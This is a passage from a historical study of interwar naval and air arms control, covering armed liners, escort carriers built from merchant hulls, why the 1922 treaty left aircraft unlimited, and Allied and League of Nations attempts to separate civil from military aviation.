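Jellicoe was probably right about a fight between a liner and a cruiser, but the American worry did not depend on liners winning such fights. He justified his figure of seventy cruisers by assigning 25 to the battle fleet and 45 to protecting trade. Armed liners had done part of the trade protection work between 1914 and 1918, and Bower accepted that they could still patrol and search ships. If Britain could call on 42 liners for this work in wartime, it had less need for 45 cruisers in peacetime. The British could answer that their merchant fleet also needed protection along 80,000 miles of sea routes, so a large fleet increased the need for cruisers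 even if its liners could replace some of them.

The American count proved realistic. In the Second World War Britain armed about fifty liners, most with old 6-inch guns, and used them mainly for patrols and convoy escort. It lost fifteen. Those that met German warships, such as the *Rawalpindi* in 1939 and the *Jervis Bay* in 1940, fared much as Jellicoe had predicted.

### How much the liners mattered to the failure

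The conference broke up on 4 August without a treaty, and the liners were at most a minor cause. In a cable to Washington on 19 July, *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Gibson) to the Secretary of State*, Hugh Gibson asked for two things he considered essential: a low limit on total tonnage, and cruisers large enough to carry an effective battery of 8-inch guns. He did not mention merchant ships. Fanning barely mentions them either, and blames the dispute over cruiser numbers and guns, and the lack of interest from President Coolidge and the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin.

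The liners gave the Americans another reason to insist on the 8-inch gun, one of the two points on which the talks failed. But their position may have been less firm than it looked. *Thorny Problem*, a newspaper report from June, reports that Admiral Hilary Jones, the senior American naval delegate, said his country would accept 6-inch guns on cruisers. That conflicts with his delegation's formal proposals, so the reporter may have misunderstood him. In July a British-Japanese compromise would have allowed Britain and the United States twelve heavy cruisers each and restricted the rest to 6-inch guns. The American secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, thought his navy could use some light cruisers, but his naval advisers opposed the deal and Coolidge refused to change the American plan.

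The London treaty of 1930 is better evidence that the liners were not decisive. Britain still had them, yet the United States accepted separate cruiser limits that allowed it more ships with larger guns and Britain more with smaller guns. No clause reduced the British allowance to offset its merchant fleet.

The argument was still used in American politics in November 1928, when Coolidge cited Britain's merchant fleet "capable of being armed" as one reason the United States was entitled to more warships, according to Time's *If they had our chance*. The United States could also respond by building fast merchant ships of its own.

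### The Merchant Marine Act of 1936

American law had treated merchant ships as a military reserve since before the Washington conference. The *Merchant Marine Act, 1920* called for a fleet that could serve as "a naval or military auxiliary" in war. A 1934 article hosted on Maritime History of the Great Lakes explained that treaty limits and lack of money prevented the navy from keeping every ship it would need. It sorted useful merchant ships into six classes, beginning with passenger ships of at least 18 knots.

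The *Merchant Marine Act, 1936* (U.S. Congress, 1936) repeated the aim and provided a better way of achieving it. A new Maritime Commission could subsidise shipowners for the extra cost of building in an American yard. The navy examined the plans of subsidised ships and could suggest changes to make the ships suitable for "economical and speedy conversion", in the words of the amended act. The government paid separately for "national defense features" that the owner would not have bought, such as extra speed. A 1938 amendment let the commission buy certain existing ships, but only if the secretary of the navy certified that they were suitable for conversion or otherwise useful in war.

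This was much the same bargain as Japan's. The Washington treaty was still in force when the United States passed the act in June 1936, but Article XIV allowed merchant ships to have both high speed and stiffened decks.

Two types of ship from the programme later became carriers. One was the C3, a freighter of about 16 knots and the largest of the commission's early standard designs for cargo ships. The other was an 18-knot tanker, several knots faster than an oil company needed. The commission arranged with Standard Oil of New Jersey for twelve of these tankers and paid for the extra engine power. The navy wanted them to refuel its fleet at sea, and neither design began as a disguised carrier.

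### Carriers from merchant hulls

The first conversion was the *Mormacmail*, a C3 that had been carrying cargo for about a year. The navy acquired it on 6 March 1941 and commissioned it as the *Long Island* on 2 June, less than three months later. The Bogue class followed, using C3 hulls that yards finished as carriers. Britain received 34 of the 45 ships. In early 1942 the navy took four of the fast tankers and converted them into the Sangamon class, which had longer flight decks and still carried large amounts of fuel.

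The largest group came from one yard. Henry Kaiser, who was known for building dams and had only recently turned to shipbuilding, offered to mass-produce small carriers at Vancouver, Washington. The Casablanca class used a new hull, built by merchant methods to a Maritime Commission design. Its reciprocating steam engines were old-fashioned, but using them left turbines and gears for destroyers. Kaiser delivered all fifty ships between 8 July 1943 and 8 July 1944.

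Britain did a simpler conversion, adding flight decks to six grain ships and thirteen tankers, which kept their civilian crews. These ships could still carry cargo because loose grain and oil passed through hatches and pipes small enough to fit around a flight deck. The grain ships had a small hangar, while the tankers kept their aircraft in the open.

The table compares these ships with the *Essex*, an American fleet carrier. Aircraft numbers are approximate and varied with the mission.

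| Ship or class | Number | Conversion or building time | Speed (knots) | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Long Island* | 1 | 3 months, conversion | 16.5 | 20 |
| Bogue class | 45 | 12 months, first ship | 18 | 28 |
| Sangamon class | 4 | 6 to 7 months, conversion | 18 | 30 |
| Casablanca class | 50 | 8 months for the first ship, just over 3 for the last | 19 | 28 |
| British grain ships | 6 | 8 months, first ship | 12 | 4 |
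| British tankers | 13 | varied | 11 to 12 | 3 |
| *Essex* | 1 | 20 months | 33 | 90 |

The fifty *Casablanca*-class carriers together displaced about 390,000 tons, almost three times the American carrier allowance under the Washington treaty. They could carry about 1,400 aircraft, the same number as fifteen or sixteen *Essex*-class carriers.

Escort carriers could not do the same work as fleet carriers. A carrier that makes 19 knots cannot keep up with a fleet moving at 30, and in light winds it needs a catapult to launch heavily loaded aircraft. Escort carriers hunted submarines, supported landings and ferried aircraft, and they did these important jobs well. But they had almost no protection. In November 1943 a single torpedo set off the bombs aboard the *Liscome Bay*, which sank in 23 minutes and killed more than 600 men. In October 1944 a Japanese force that included the *Yamato* caught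 a group of escort carriers off Samar in the Philippines. The carriers could not outrun it, and Japanese gunfire sank the *Gambier Bay*. The *Junyō* and *Hiyō*, at 25.5 knots, came closer than any of these ships to serving as fleet carriers, but Japan had paid for that speed when it ordered them as liners.

### Why merchant yards produced no battleships

A large merchant shipbuilding industry did not help much with building capital ships, which mattered most to the negotiators of 1922. Britain launched more merchant tonnage than any other country in 1938, yet it was so short of armour that it ordered some from Czechoslovakia. John Brown, the Clydebank yard that had built the *Lusitania*, laid the keel of Britain's last battleship, the *Vanguard*, in October 1941. To save time, the navy designed the ship around four 15-inch turrets left over from the conversion of the *Courageous* and *Glorious*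 to carriers in the 1920s. Even so, the ship did not enter service until 1946, partly because other work took priority.

A breakout, meaning a rapid move past a treaty limit before rivals can respond, would therefore have produced small carriers, transports and escorts. Its speed would have depended on what already existed. A government with suitable ships afloat could have had a few slow carriers in three to seven months, provided it also had the lifts, arresting gear, aircraft and pilots. Output on Kaiser's scale required a new yard. Work on the Vancouver site began in early 1942, and the first carrier came about a year and a half later, in a country already at war and without peacetime budget limits. The *Long Island* entered service almost five years after the 1936 act and four and a half years after the treaty limits lapsed.

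The Washington treaty's two-year notice period was longer than any of these conversions took, so a power that gave notice would have left its rivals time to convert ships of their own. By cheating, a power might have gained several months, but it would have had to take fast merchant ships off published routes and fit them with flight decks in yards that foreign officers watched.

Rivals with more ships and yards could also have responded to a breakout in the same way. This made one unattractive to Japan in the 1920s, when American yards had recently launched nearly seven times as much merchant tonnage in a year as Japanese yards. By the late 1930s the deterrent looked weaker, because American yards had shrunk and Japan had begun a programme of convertible ships. If the limits had still applied in 1940, Japan could probably have added several small carriers before the United States matched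 them. It would have gained an advantage in scouting, ferrying and convoy work, and perhaps in supporting a landing, but American yards would have overtaken it within two or three years.

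## Why the treaties limited carriers but not aircraft

None of the three naval treaties limited how many aircraft a navy could own, or how far and fast they could fly. The negotiators of 1922 considered such limits and asked a committee of air officers whether they could work. The committee concluded they could not, mainly because civil aeroplanes were too easy to turn into military ones. The 1922 treaty instead limited aircraft carriers, which foreign naval attachés could count.

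### The committee's options

The committee's members included Rear Admiral Moffett of the American navy's aviation bureau. Their report was ready by 29 December 1921, according to Taranaki Daily News' *Air Forces* (1921), a press cable from Washington. The cable says the committee could not recommend how many military aeroplanes each nation should have, because nobody could limit the peacetime number of aeroplanes that "could easily be converted into war machines". Aviation Week (1922), an American trade magazine, printed the report on 30 January, a week before the powers signed the treaty. The committee had considered limiting the number of military aircraft, their engine power, the size of airships, the number of pilots and air budgets.

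A government under a limit on numbers could have kept its surplus aeroplanes in civil use and armed them when war came. Even an honest count would have been hard to interpret, because aeroplanes of wood and fabric wore out within a few years and newer types made them obsolete almost as quickly. Two air forces of equal size could therefore differ greatly in strength. The committee's tables of the five powers' air forces, as Aviation Week printed them in February, separated authorised from actual strength and included aircraft in immediate reserve. A treaty would have had to specify which of these figures counted.

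A limit on total horsepower would have counted a bomber as more than a small scout, but airliners and bombers used the same engines. The same issue of the magazine described a new Fokker airliner that carried ten passengers on a single 400-horsepower Liberty engine. The United States had developed the Liberty for military aircraft during the war, and the navy's Douglas DT-2 torpedo bomber also used it.

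Either limit alone would also have changed what air forces bought. If a treaty limited only numbers, countries would build larger bombers, and if it limited only horsepower, they would build more small aircraft. Swedish delegates raised this problem in April 1927, when a League of Nations commission was preparing for a general disarmament conference. Papers Past's *Question of Limitation*, a newspaper report from Geneva, describes their proposal to limit both.

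Budgets were hard to compare because governments divided their aviation spending in different ways. France's air budget for 1922 was about 436 million francs, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes*. The war ministry received 246 million of this for army squadrons at home and in North Africa. Another 147 million went to a separate aviation department, which spent 45 million of it on prizes and subsidies for commercial flying. Those prizes and subsidies exceeded the navy's whole share. A foreign official would have had to decide whether the subsidies were meant to help an industry or prepare for war.

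The number of pilots was a more promising measure, because training a good pilot took longer than building an aeroplane. The Italian member of the committee favoured a limit on pilots in the permanent armed forces. But airlines also trained and employed pilots, and an air force could move its pilots into the reserve after a short period of service and train replacements.

Inspectors would have had to visit aerodromes, factories and flying schools to check any of these limits, but the naval treaty that the five powers were about to sign provided for no inspectors.

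### The exception for airships

The committee made an exception for airships, which it thought the powers could limit. A large rigid airship was more than 600 feet long, needed a shed big enough to hold it, and took many months to build. Few firms could make one. A foreign observer could count airships in much the same way as battleships.

Airships had civilian uses too. A German company had carried thousands of passengers in Zeppelins before the war, and a passenger Zeppelin could also carry bombs. But the committee rejected limits on aeroplanes and not on airships, so civilian use alone was not enough to rule out a limit. The important difference was that a country could not hide a large number of airships or build them quickly.

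The powers did not act on the exception, and the treaty does not limit airships. They probably had little to gain from such a limit. None of the five had a large airship fleet, and the British airship *R38*, which the American navy was buying, had broken up over Hull in August 1921, killing 44 people.

The committee also left the rules for using aircraft in war to a later conference. Jurists drafted these rules at The Hague in 1923, but governments never ratified them.

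### Civil aviation in 1922

Civil aviation was still too small to provide much of an air force. Aviation Week reported that the French merchant air fleet had grown from 46 aeroplanes to 258 in three years, but this was still small beside the French air force, then the largest in the world. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, an American government research body, found that commercial aviation had made "very little headway" in the year to June 1922. It blamed a shortage of airways and landing fields and the lack of federal licensing. Naval and military aircraft had improved considerably over the same period. In Britain, Major-General Seely complained in Parliament that the reserve civil aviation was supposed to provide for the Royal Air Force had "almost entirely disappeared" (Hansard, 1922).

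The committee's argument was therefore stronger about the future of aviation than about its state at the time. The treaty was to last until at least the end of 1936, by which time airlines might own thousands of fast aircraft. A limit on military aircraft could have worked for a few years and then become much easier to evade.

The argument was also weaker for carrier aircraft. A carrier aeroplane needed a strong undercarriage, gear to stop it on deck and, if it was to sink ships, a way to carry a torpedo. An ordinary airliner had none of these, and was often too large for a carrier's lifts. The powers could perhaps have limited aircraft equipped for carriers without interfering much with airlines, but navies would still have been free to attack ships with land-based aircraft.

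### What the carrier limit controlled

The United States proposed a carrier limit before the committee reported. Its plan of November 1921 allowed Britain and the United States 80,000 tons of carriers each and Japan 48,000, and ruled out a limit on naval aircraft. The committee reached the same conclusion about aircraft, which left the carrier limit as the only restraint on air power at sea.

Limiting carrier tonnage only loosely limited the number of aircraft a fleet could take with it. The table shows how many aircraft Britain or the United States could have carried if it had filled its 135,000 tons entirely with carriers like the *Lexington*, the *Ranger* or the British *Glorious*. The figures for the *Lexington* and *Ranger* use the weights and air groups given earlier. The *Glorious* carried 48 aircraft on a standard displacement of 22,500 tons; the 26,500 tons given earlier is closer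 to its loaded weight.

| Carrier | Aircraft per 1,000 tons | Aircraft on 135,000 tons |
|---|---|---|
| *Glorious* | 2.1 | about 290 |
| *Lexington* | 2.4 | about 320 |
| *Ranger* | 5.2 | about 700 |

One navy could therefore have more than twice as many carrier aircraft as another with the same carrier tonnage. Much of the difference arose because the British normally kept all their aircraft in the hangar, while the Americans parked many on the flight deck. American officers could add aircraft to a carrier without increasing its treaty tonnage, because standard displacement measured the ship as its designers had equipped it. A few dozen light aircraft would have added little weight anyway.

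The articles on carriers in Foreign Relations of the United States regulate tonnage, guns and replacement, but do not mention the size of an air group or restrict aircraft based ashore. A navy could train as many pilots as it could pay for, keep spare aircraft for its carriers, and replace slow aircraft with faster ones every few years, while a carrier had to last twenty years.

The limit on ships had some indirect effect on the number of aircraft. When Congress authorised a larger fleet in March 1934, it tied the number of naval aircraft to the needs of a "treaty navy". Planners needed aircraft for the carriers, battleships and cruisers that the treaties allowed, so the treaties helped to set the total they started from. This was an American choice, and another country could have bought aircraft without reference to its fleet.

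### Growth between 1922 and 1941

The treaty saved a great deal of money on battleships, but the American navy's air arm did not receive it at once. In April 1922, two months after the powers signed the treaty, a House committee offered $7,866,500 for naval aviation, according to Aviation Week. The president had approved an estimate of $17 million. The air arm also had problems that more money would not have solved. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Report Lampert Aircraft Committee* (1926) summarises a later House inquiry, which found that naval airmen had little chance of reaching high command and that this lowered their morale.

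The American navy's aircraft numbers grew faster later. In 1926 Congress approved a five-year programme to give the navy 1,000 useful aeroplanes, and in May 1938 it raised the figure to at least 3,000. By the time Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the navy and Marine Corps had 5,233 aircraft, including trainers. The treaty limits cannot account for most of the increase after 1936, because they had expired and the United States was adding ships as well as aircraft.

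Aircraft performance improved as much as numbers did. The next table compares three naval torpedo bombers. The American navy bought the Douglas DT-2 from 1922 and later flew it from the *Langley*. The other two were in service in 1941. The figures are approximate, since range depends on load and speed.

| | Douglas DT-2 (United States) | Fairey Swordfish (Britain) | Nakajima B5N2 (Japan) |
|---|---|---|---|
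| Date | 1922 | 1941 | 1941 |
| Top speed (mph) | 100 | 140 | 235 |
| Range (miles) | 290 | 520 | 610 |
| Weapon load (lb) | 1,800 | 1,600 | 1,800 |

All three aircraft carried one torpedo of about the same weight. The improvement was in how far and how quickly they could deliver it. The Japanese aircraft had about twice the range of the DT-2, so a carrier could threaten roughly four times the area of sea. At top speed it covered 100 miles in 26 minutes, compared with an hour for the DT-2, which left an enemy much less time to prepare. Better aircraft therefore made each ton of carrier far more effective in 1941 than in 1922, even if the ship itself had not changed.

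This growth was not automatic. Britain had the same freedom as Japan to build fast naval aircraft, but in 1941 it was still using the Swordfish, a biplane little more than half as fast as the Japanese bomber. The Royal Air Force had controlled British carrier aircraft for most of the period and had given them low priority. Slow aircraft could still be effective, as when Swordfish crippled the *Bismarck* in May 1941.

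### Japan's land-based naval bombers

Japan's clearest use of the gap was a force of navy bombers that flew from land. The treaties did not limit them because they needed no carrier. The navy began work on a large land-based attack aircraft in 1932, when Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, was in charge of the technical side of naval aviation. The bombers were meant to fly from Japan's Pacific islands and weaken the American fleet on its way west, before it fought Japan's smaller fleet.

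Mitsubishi's G3M first flew in July 1935. It could carry a torpedo or about 1,800 pounds of bombs, and had a maximum range of about 2,700 miles, though not with a full load. Ten years earlier, according to Time's *Direct Hits*, senior officers on the US Navy's General Board believed that aeroplanes could not reach distant overseas areas "with any effective military load". In August 1937 G3Ms flew from Kyushu across the sea and bombed Nanjing, more than 600 miles away.

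On 10 December 1941, about 85 land-based Japanese naval bombers, G3Ms and the newer G4Ms, attacked two British capital ships off Malaya. They sank both and lost three aircraft. One of the ships, the *Repulse*, had been on the 1922 list of capital ships that Britain could keep. The other, the *Prince of Wales*, was a battleship with 14-inch guns, designed to the limits of the 1936 treaty. Britain had laid its keel on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty pause in building capital ships ended.

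The timing of Japan's naval air expansion suggests that the treaties encouraged it. Many Japanese naval officers bitterly opposed the London treaty of 1930. In 1931 the government approved a new naval programme that included 14 air groups, partly to compensate for what the navy had given up. The navy could not legally match American tonnage, but land-based bombers offered another way to attack American battleships.

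Long-range twin-engined aircraft would probably have been developed even without the treaties. By the mid-1930s, metal construction, better engines and retractable undercarriages had made them possible in several countries, and airlines were buying them. The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce of America's *The Aircraft Year Book for 1935* (1935) opens with a picture of a Dutch national airline's Douglas transport flying over Rotterdam. Mitsubishi's G3M bomber could also be converted to civil use, and in 1939 a Japanese newspaper sent a converted one around the world.

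Japan's actions after the limits expired also weaken the case that the treaties led it to develop land-based bombers. The navy issued its requirements for the G4M in September 1937, nine months after the limits on ships had lapsed. It could now build as many carriers as it could afford, but it still wanted a better land-based bomber. By then Japan was also at war in China, where such aircraft were useful regardless of the American fleet.

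The American and British navies were under similar treaty limits but did not build land-based bomber forces like Japan's. In Britain, the Royal Air Force owned the land-based aircraft. In the United States, a 1931 agreement between the heads of the two services left land-based coastal defence to the army's airmen, and the navy concentrated on carriers and flying boats. Japan had no separate air force, so its navy was free to buy bombers. The best explanation is that the treaties gave Japan another reason to spend money on a weapon that engineers were already making practical, and that Japan's military organisation let the navy do so. The treaties may have led Japan to build the force a few years earlier or make it larger, but they did not create the opportunity.

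### Whether the treaty should have covered aircraft

Some negotiators saw at once that leaving out aircraft might undermine the treaty. Salmond (1922), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, his report as New Zealand's delegate, regretted that the powers had been unable to limit aircraft. He warned that the treaty restricted the battleship but not "the most formidable enemy which that ship may have to encounter". He also thought the growing power of aircraft made it uncertain how useful the limited fleets would be in future. A year later, according to Hansard (1923), the MP Edmund Morel asked the British government to call a conference with the United States on military aircraft. He gave as his reason that some powers had greatly enlarged their air forces while the League of Nations discussed limits.

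Salmond was right about the danger, but the treaty was still valuable. The powers had wanted above all to stop an expensive race in capital ships, and the treaty did that for almost fifteen years. Aircraft were less of a threat to a well-defended fleet at sea in the 1920s than in 1941, and by the time they posed that greater threat, the limits on total tonnage had lapsed. Leaving out aircraft would have mattered much more if the treaty had lasted into the 1940s, because the ratio of battleships would have become a steadily poorer measure of relative naval strength.

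A treaty that covered aircraft would also have been much harder to agree. In his legal study *Aerial Bombardment*, Royse (1928) argued that no power had ever voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. He found that conferences had banned weapons such as poison and soft-nosed bullets, which armies could do without. His rule is too strong, since battleships were effective weapons in 1922 and the powers scrapped dozens of them. But they could do so because the treaty cut the main rivals' fleets together and left each with a known share, and nobody could offer a similar guarantee for aircraft.

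Captain J. O. Fisher of the US Navy gave part of the reason in his introduction to the book. He wrote that if all countries sank their warships, the country with the largest merchant fleet could arm it and command the sea, and the country with the largest commercial air fleet could command the air. A limit on military aircraft alone would have favoured whichever country had the most civil aircraft. That would have worried the United States in 1922, when its commercial aviation had barely begun, and given France another reason to subsidise its airlines. To remove this advantage, the powers would have had to limit airlines too.

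To limit aircraft, the five countries would also have had to include their armies in the negotiations. Most military aircraft belonged to armies or separate air forces, and France had refused at Washington to discuss cuts to its army while it feared Germany. Any limit on European air forces would have depended on Germany and the Soviet Union, which were not at the conference. The naval agreement would have become a general disarmament treaty, which governments failed to agree on in the following decade even at a conference devoted to it.

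The case for leaving out aircraft is therefore strong for 1922 and somewhat weaker for the later treaties. By 1930 the negotiators were willing to limit aircraft on some ships, allowing an exempt auxiliary with aircraft launchers to operate no more than three at sea. They could have written a similar limit for each carrier, and attachés could often have counted the aircraft on deck. But a navy could have evaded such a limit by keeping extra aircraft ashore and flying them aboard when war began. The limit would have made peacetime fleets easier to compare but done little to restrict their wartime strength, and it would not have covered Japan's land-based bombers.

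## Attempts to control civil aviation, 1919 to 1934

When the air officers at Washington were deciding that civil aeroplanes made air forces impossible to limit, the Allies were already trying to separate civil from military aircraft in Germany. The Treaty of Versailles, which they had imposed in 1919, banned German military aircraft, so they had to decide which German aircraft were civil. They classified aircraft by measured performance and enforced limits on it for about four years. A decade later, governments at the World Disarmament Conference in Geneva discussed abolishing all air forces and met the same difficulty. They considered putting the world's airlines under international ownership but reached no agreement.

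### The ban on German aircraft

Article 198 of the Versailles treaty barred Germany from having any military or naval air force. The other air clauses, printed with official notes in the US State Department's *Section III.—Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)*, required Germany to hand over its military aircraft, spare engines, bombs, airship sheds and hydrogen plants. They also banned it from making or importing any aircraft, including civil ones, for six months after the treaty took effect in January 1920.

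The Allies extended the building ban because they were not satisfied with the handover. Germany accepted the extension in May 1921, after the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr. It also promised to accept whatever definition of civil aviation the Allies wrote.

Vocke's history of German aircraft registration, *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934* (1981), lists 135 civil aircraft that Allied inspectors had approved by March 1921, of which 122 were former military machines. Germany's largest airline flew mostly wartime two-seaters.

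Vocke describes many ways companies evaded the ban. They left approved aircraft outside for the inspectors and hid newer ones in nearby buildings. They cut approval stamps out of crashed aircraft and put them into better ones of the same type, and they stored engines behind false walls. In February 1922 the inspectors counted 190 aircraft that German firms had built or were still building in breach of the ban. About 100 were Junkers F 13s, small all-metal airliners. The manufacturers argued that the Allies had already approved these types as civil. The two sides agreed that the Allies would take a quarter of the aircraft and release the rest when the ban ended, but many of the F 13s had already left the country.

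### Nine rules for a civil aircraft

German firms could build civil aircraft again from 5 May 1922, under nine Allied rules that distinguished civil from military aircraft. The Evening Post's *German Aircraft* (1922) reported that the rules set limits on weight, dimensions, speed and engine power. An aircraft that exceeded the limits counted as military, whatever its use. Vocke adds that the limits on engine power also restricted rate of climb, ceiling and load.

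Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament two of the limits on German civil aircraft (Hansard, *German aviation restrictions*). An aircraft could fly no faster than 170 kilometres an hour at 2,000 metres, and its useful load, including crew and instruments, could not exceed 600 kilograms. Two crew members at 80 kilograms each would have left 440 kilograms, enough for about five passengers without luggage.

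A small Allied body, the Aeronautical Committee of Guarantee, enforced the rules. Manufacturers had to send it a description of each new aircraft before building it, and it published the types it approved. The committee could therefore stop a forbidden aircraft at the design stage, and firms learned whether a design was allowed before spending money on construction. Vocke notes that some firms submitted designs they might never build, to keep their options open.

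The rules also applied to aircraft that already existed. The Staaken E 4/20, finished in September 1920, was a four-engined metal airliner for 12 to 18 passengers. Twelve passengers alone would have weighed about 960 kilograms, well over the limit. The aircraft could also fly at more than 200 kilometres an hour, nearly as fast as the best fighters of 1920. It was an excellent airliner for its time, but the Allies had it scrapped in November 1922. The same month they condemned six Rumpler biplanes that a government survey office used for aerial photography, although these were long out of date as warplanes.

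The limits had to be low to work. A slow aircraft carrying five passengers would have made a poor bomber, so the Allies could be fairly sure that any aircraft they approved was harmless. But speed and carrying capacity were useful to airlines as well as air forces, and German airlines had to do without them. German manufacturers complained that the rules also blocked experiments that would have made flying safer.

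German firms could avoid the rules by opening factories abroad, and the German government funded this to help them keep up with new technology. Junkers opened factories in Russia and Sweden, Dornier in Switzerland and Italy, and Rohrbach, whose chief designer had built the Staaken airliner, in Denmark. The Allies' right to inspect factories in Germany did not extend to a German firm's factory in Sweden, for example.

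### Why the Allies lifted the limits

The figures soon went out of date. In March 1924 Germany asked for looser rules because aviation had advanced since 1922, and the Allied experts unanimously agreed to some changes. From June 1925 the speed limit was 180 kilometres an hour and the load limit was 900 kilograms, up by half in three years. The Allies would have had to keep raising the load limit or let German airlines fall further behind.

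The Allies gave up the limits in 1926, mainly for political and commercial reasons. The Locarno agreements of October 1925 had settled Germany's western borders, and Germany was about to join the League of Nations. Germany had also gained leverage when the Allies' right to fly over its territory expired in January 1923, according to the US State Department's *Aerial navigation (Art. 313 to 320)*. It then required foreign commercial aircraft to get special permission and confiscated 14 French aircraft that lacked it. On 22 May 1926 France and Germany signed an air navigation agreement, and the Allies agreed the same day to end the restrictions, which suggests a bargain.

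Germany confirmed that it would have no military air force. The new agreement limited who could fly instead of limiting aircraft performance. Over six years, at most 36 soldiers and sailors and at most 50 police officers could hold pilots' licences. Germany also had to keep lists of its aircraft factories, engines, pilots and flying organisations for the League. These rules restricted airlines less, but they did not count an ex-officer flying for an airline as a soldier. A newspaper report of April 1926, *An Air-Service Question*, describes the employment of former air force officers in commercial flying as one of the last points in dispute.

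The German army took a close interest in civil aviation. Ernst Brandenburg, who had led bomber raids on London in 1917, headed the transport ministry's aviation department. *ヴェルサイユ体制下ドイツ航空機産業と秘密再軍備（4）*, a Japanese study of the German aircraft industry by Nagamine (永岑), counts 3,284 aircraft built in Germany between 1920 and 1932, of which 343 were military. The Nazi government announced in March 1935 that it had an air force.

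The German case shows that inspectors could sort aircraft by measurement, at least for a few years and with serious harm to civil flying. It is poor evidence of what equal powers would have accepted, since no government at Geneva would have scrapped its best airliner on a foreign committee's orders. Vaynman and Volpe warn that when victors impose controls on a defeated country, it is hard to separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the victors' power.

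### The French plan

The Geneva conference opened in February 1932. Years of preparatory work had used the nine German rules as a starting point for distinguishing civil from military aircraft. Units of measurement also had to be agreed. The League of Nations' *Conference Documents, Volume I* (1932) lists an expert report on a standard way to measure the horsepower of aircraft engines, equivalent to the naval treaties' standard displacement.

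André Tardieu, the French war minister, surprised the other delegations on 5 February with a plan to give the League its own armed force. According to the newspaper report *Armed Disarmament*, the force would include a fleet of large bombers. The plan would also put civil air transport under international control.

In April, France submitted the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932), which explained the second idea. France argued that placing weapons on a civil aircraft was "sufficient to convert it into a military machine". A country that limited its air force would therefore have to fear its neighbour's airlines, and air forces would keep growing to match those airlines.

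Under the proposal, only new bodies called International Air Transport Unions could own large transport aircraft. All European countries would belong to a single union, which might also include Africa and Asia. An assembly of member states would decide which routes to open or close, and a council would award the routes to international operating companies, whose pilots would come from the member countries in fair proportion. Members would pay annual subsidies, and the union would divide its orders for new aircraft among the members' factories.

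The League would supervise the unions and could requisition their aircraft to act against an aggressor. Member states would promise not to requisition or capture these aircraft. Countries could keep their own civil aircraft up to a maximum weight, but the memorandum left the figure blank. France conceded that a limit on engine power might be needed too.

The memorandum did not solve the problem of seizure. Aerodromes would remain national property, so on any night some large aircraft would be on German soil with German ground staff, whoever owned them. A government that had decided on war could take them in an hour. Mixed crews and scattered bases would have made this harder, and a League air force might have punished it. Supporters therefore usually linked the international airline to an international air force or air police. *World police for world peace* (2009), a study of the idea, points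 out that such a force would have required countries to give up command of at least part of their air forces, probably to the League. Some people hoped, and others feared, that this would be the beginning of a world state.

France may not have expected the plan to succeed. Arthur Temperley, a British military adviser at Geneva, thought those who wrote it "did not mean to disarm at all", and *France and the World Disarmament Conference* finds support for this in the French foreign ministry's archives. The plan would have protected France's strong position by delaying disarmament until the League had an army. But its argument about airliners did not depend on whether France was sincere, and other governments adopted that argument.

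### Bombers, airliners and the arithmetic of abolition

Converted airliners, like armed liners, would matter more as limits became tighter. If two countries had 500 military aircraft each, and one also had 100 airliners that could carry bombs, it would have a 20 per cent lead. If a treaty cut both air forces to 100 aircraft, the same airliners would double that country's strength. If the treaty abolished air forces, the airliners would be the only bombers left.

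Germany was barred from having an air force and wanted other countries to disarm to its level. In May 1932 its delegate asked the conference's Air Commission to class all military aviation as offensive, which would have marked it for abolition or international control. He argued that the Versailles treaty had abolished German military aviation because it was offensive. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932) reports that the commission rejected the motion by 22 votes to 7. It resolved instead, without committing any country to act, that all air armaments could be used offensively to some extent.

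On 23 July the conference agreed in principle to ban air attacks on civilians. It also agreed to abolish all bombing, but only if governments could agree on how to enforce the ban. Civil aircraft above certain limits would have to come under an international system. Salvador de Madariaga of Spain, who had the job of proposing what to do next, warned in *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* (1932) that a ban on attacking civilians would be "purely theoretical" unless countries also restricted bombing itself. He found that a subcommittee had drafted rules on civil aircraft, crews, subsidies and publicity, but had not begun work on supervision or the international system, the two hardest parts.

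### The British draft of 1933

In January 1933 Britain suggested that the main air powers form a committee to study abolishing all military aircraft and placing civil aviation under international control. Anthony Eden, a junior foreign minister, defended the idea on 16 February. According to the newspaper report *Military Aviation*, he warned that unregulated air development would "bring stark tragedy". Hugh Gibson, who had led the American delegation at the 1927 naval conference, replied that geography made the proposed control unfeasible for the United States, according to *British Proposals*, another report of the debate.

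Gibson had a point about distance. A converted airliner could reach Paris from western Germany in a couple of hours, but no airliner of 1933 could cross the Atlantic with a load of bombs. American airlines mostly flew between American cities, thousands of miles from any possible enemy. Putting them under international ownership would have disrupted a large domestic business without making anyone much safer.

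Britain presented a full draft treaty on 16 March, printed as the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933). It banned bombing from the air, "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions". A permanent commission would then work out how to abolish military aircraft, provided that governments could effectively supervise civil aviation. If they could not, the commission would decide the minimum number of military aircraft each country needed.

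Meanwhile, countries would cut their air forces to fixed ceilings over the treaty's five years. Each could keep up to another 25 per cent in immediate reserve.

| Ceiling on military aeroplanes | Countries |
|---|---|
| 500 | Britain, France, Italy, Japan, Soviet Union, United States |
| 200 | Czechoslovakia, Poland, Spain, Yugoslavia |
| 150 | Belgium, Netherlands, Romania |
| 100 | China, Turkey |
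| 75 | Greece, Norway, Siam, Sweden, Switzerland |
| 50 | Denmark, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania |
| 25 | Finland, Portugal |

Germany is missing from the table. Countries without military aircraft had to keep to their position on 1 January 1933, so the German ceiling was in effect zero. France and its allies Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland, Romania and Yugoslavia could have had 1,400 aircraft between them. Small countries had their own reason to worry about airliners, since 25 converted machines would have matched the whole Finnish air force.

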